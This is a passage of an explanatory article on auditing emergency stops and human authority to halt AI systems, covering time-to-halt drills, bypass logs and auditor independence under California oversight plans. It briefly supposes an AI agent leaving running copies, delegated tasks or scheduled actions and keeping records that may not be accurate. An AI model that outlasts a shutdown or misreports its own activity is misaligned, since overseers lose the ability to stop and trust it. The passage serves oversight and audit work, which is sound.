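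Time to halt should start when the fault begins, because a clock that starts with the alert leaves out any delay in detection. AISI's staff acted within an hour of an alert that came up to three days late. An auditor should also look at the slow cases instead of the average. Suppose harm begins after 60 seconds, and in ten drills the operator stops the system nine times in 30 seconds and once in four minutes. The average is

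(9 × 30 + 240) ÷ 10 = 51 seconds

which looks safe, although one drill in ten ended in harm. For an AI agent, the clock should run until every copy, delegated task and scheduled action has stopped, and the auditor should search for them independently of the agent's own records.

Bypass logs cover the days when nobody is running a drill. They can show how long each stop was out of service, who authorised it, and whether the bypass outlasted its limit. The two kinds of evidence combine by multiplication. If a stop works in 99% of drills but the log shows that it was switched off 5% of the time, the chance that it works when needed is about

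0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94

so it would fail about six times in a hundred instead of once. An empty log proves little unless the auditor compares it with the state of the equipment. The recorder channel that should have logged Tangmere's isolating cock had been dead for almost 11 months.

Companies can prepare for all three tests by putting their best operator on shift, scheduling drills for quiet hours or stopping the recording of short bypasses. Auditors therefore have to be willing to annoy the company, which is difficult if the company chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence.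 The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for the verifying organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

An audit needs to test whether staff have the authority to stop a system, separately from whether the stop button works. An auditor could arrive at three in the morning and ask the most junior person monitoring the system to stop it without phoning anyone. If that person asks whether they are allowed to, they are unsure of their authority, a problem that inspecting the button would not reveal.
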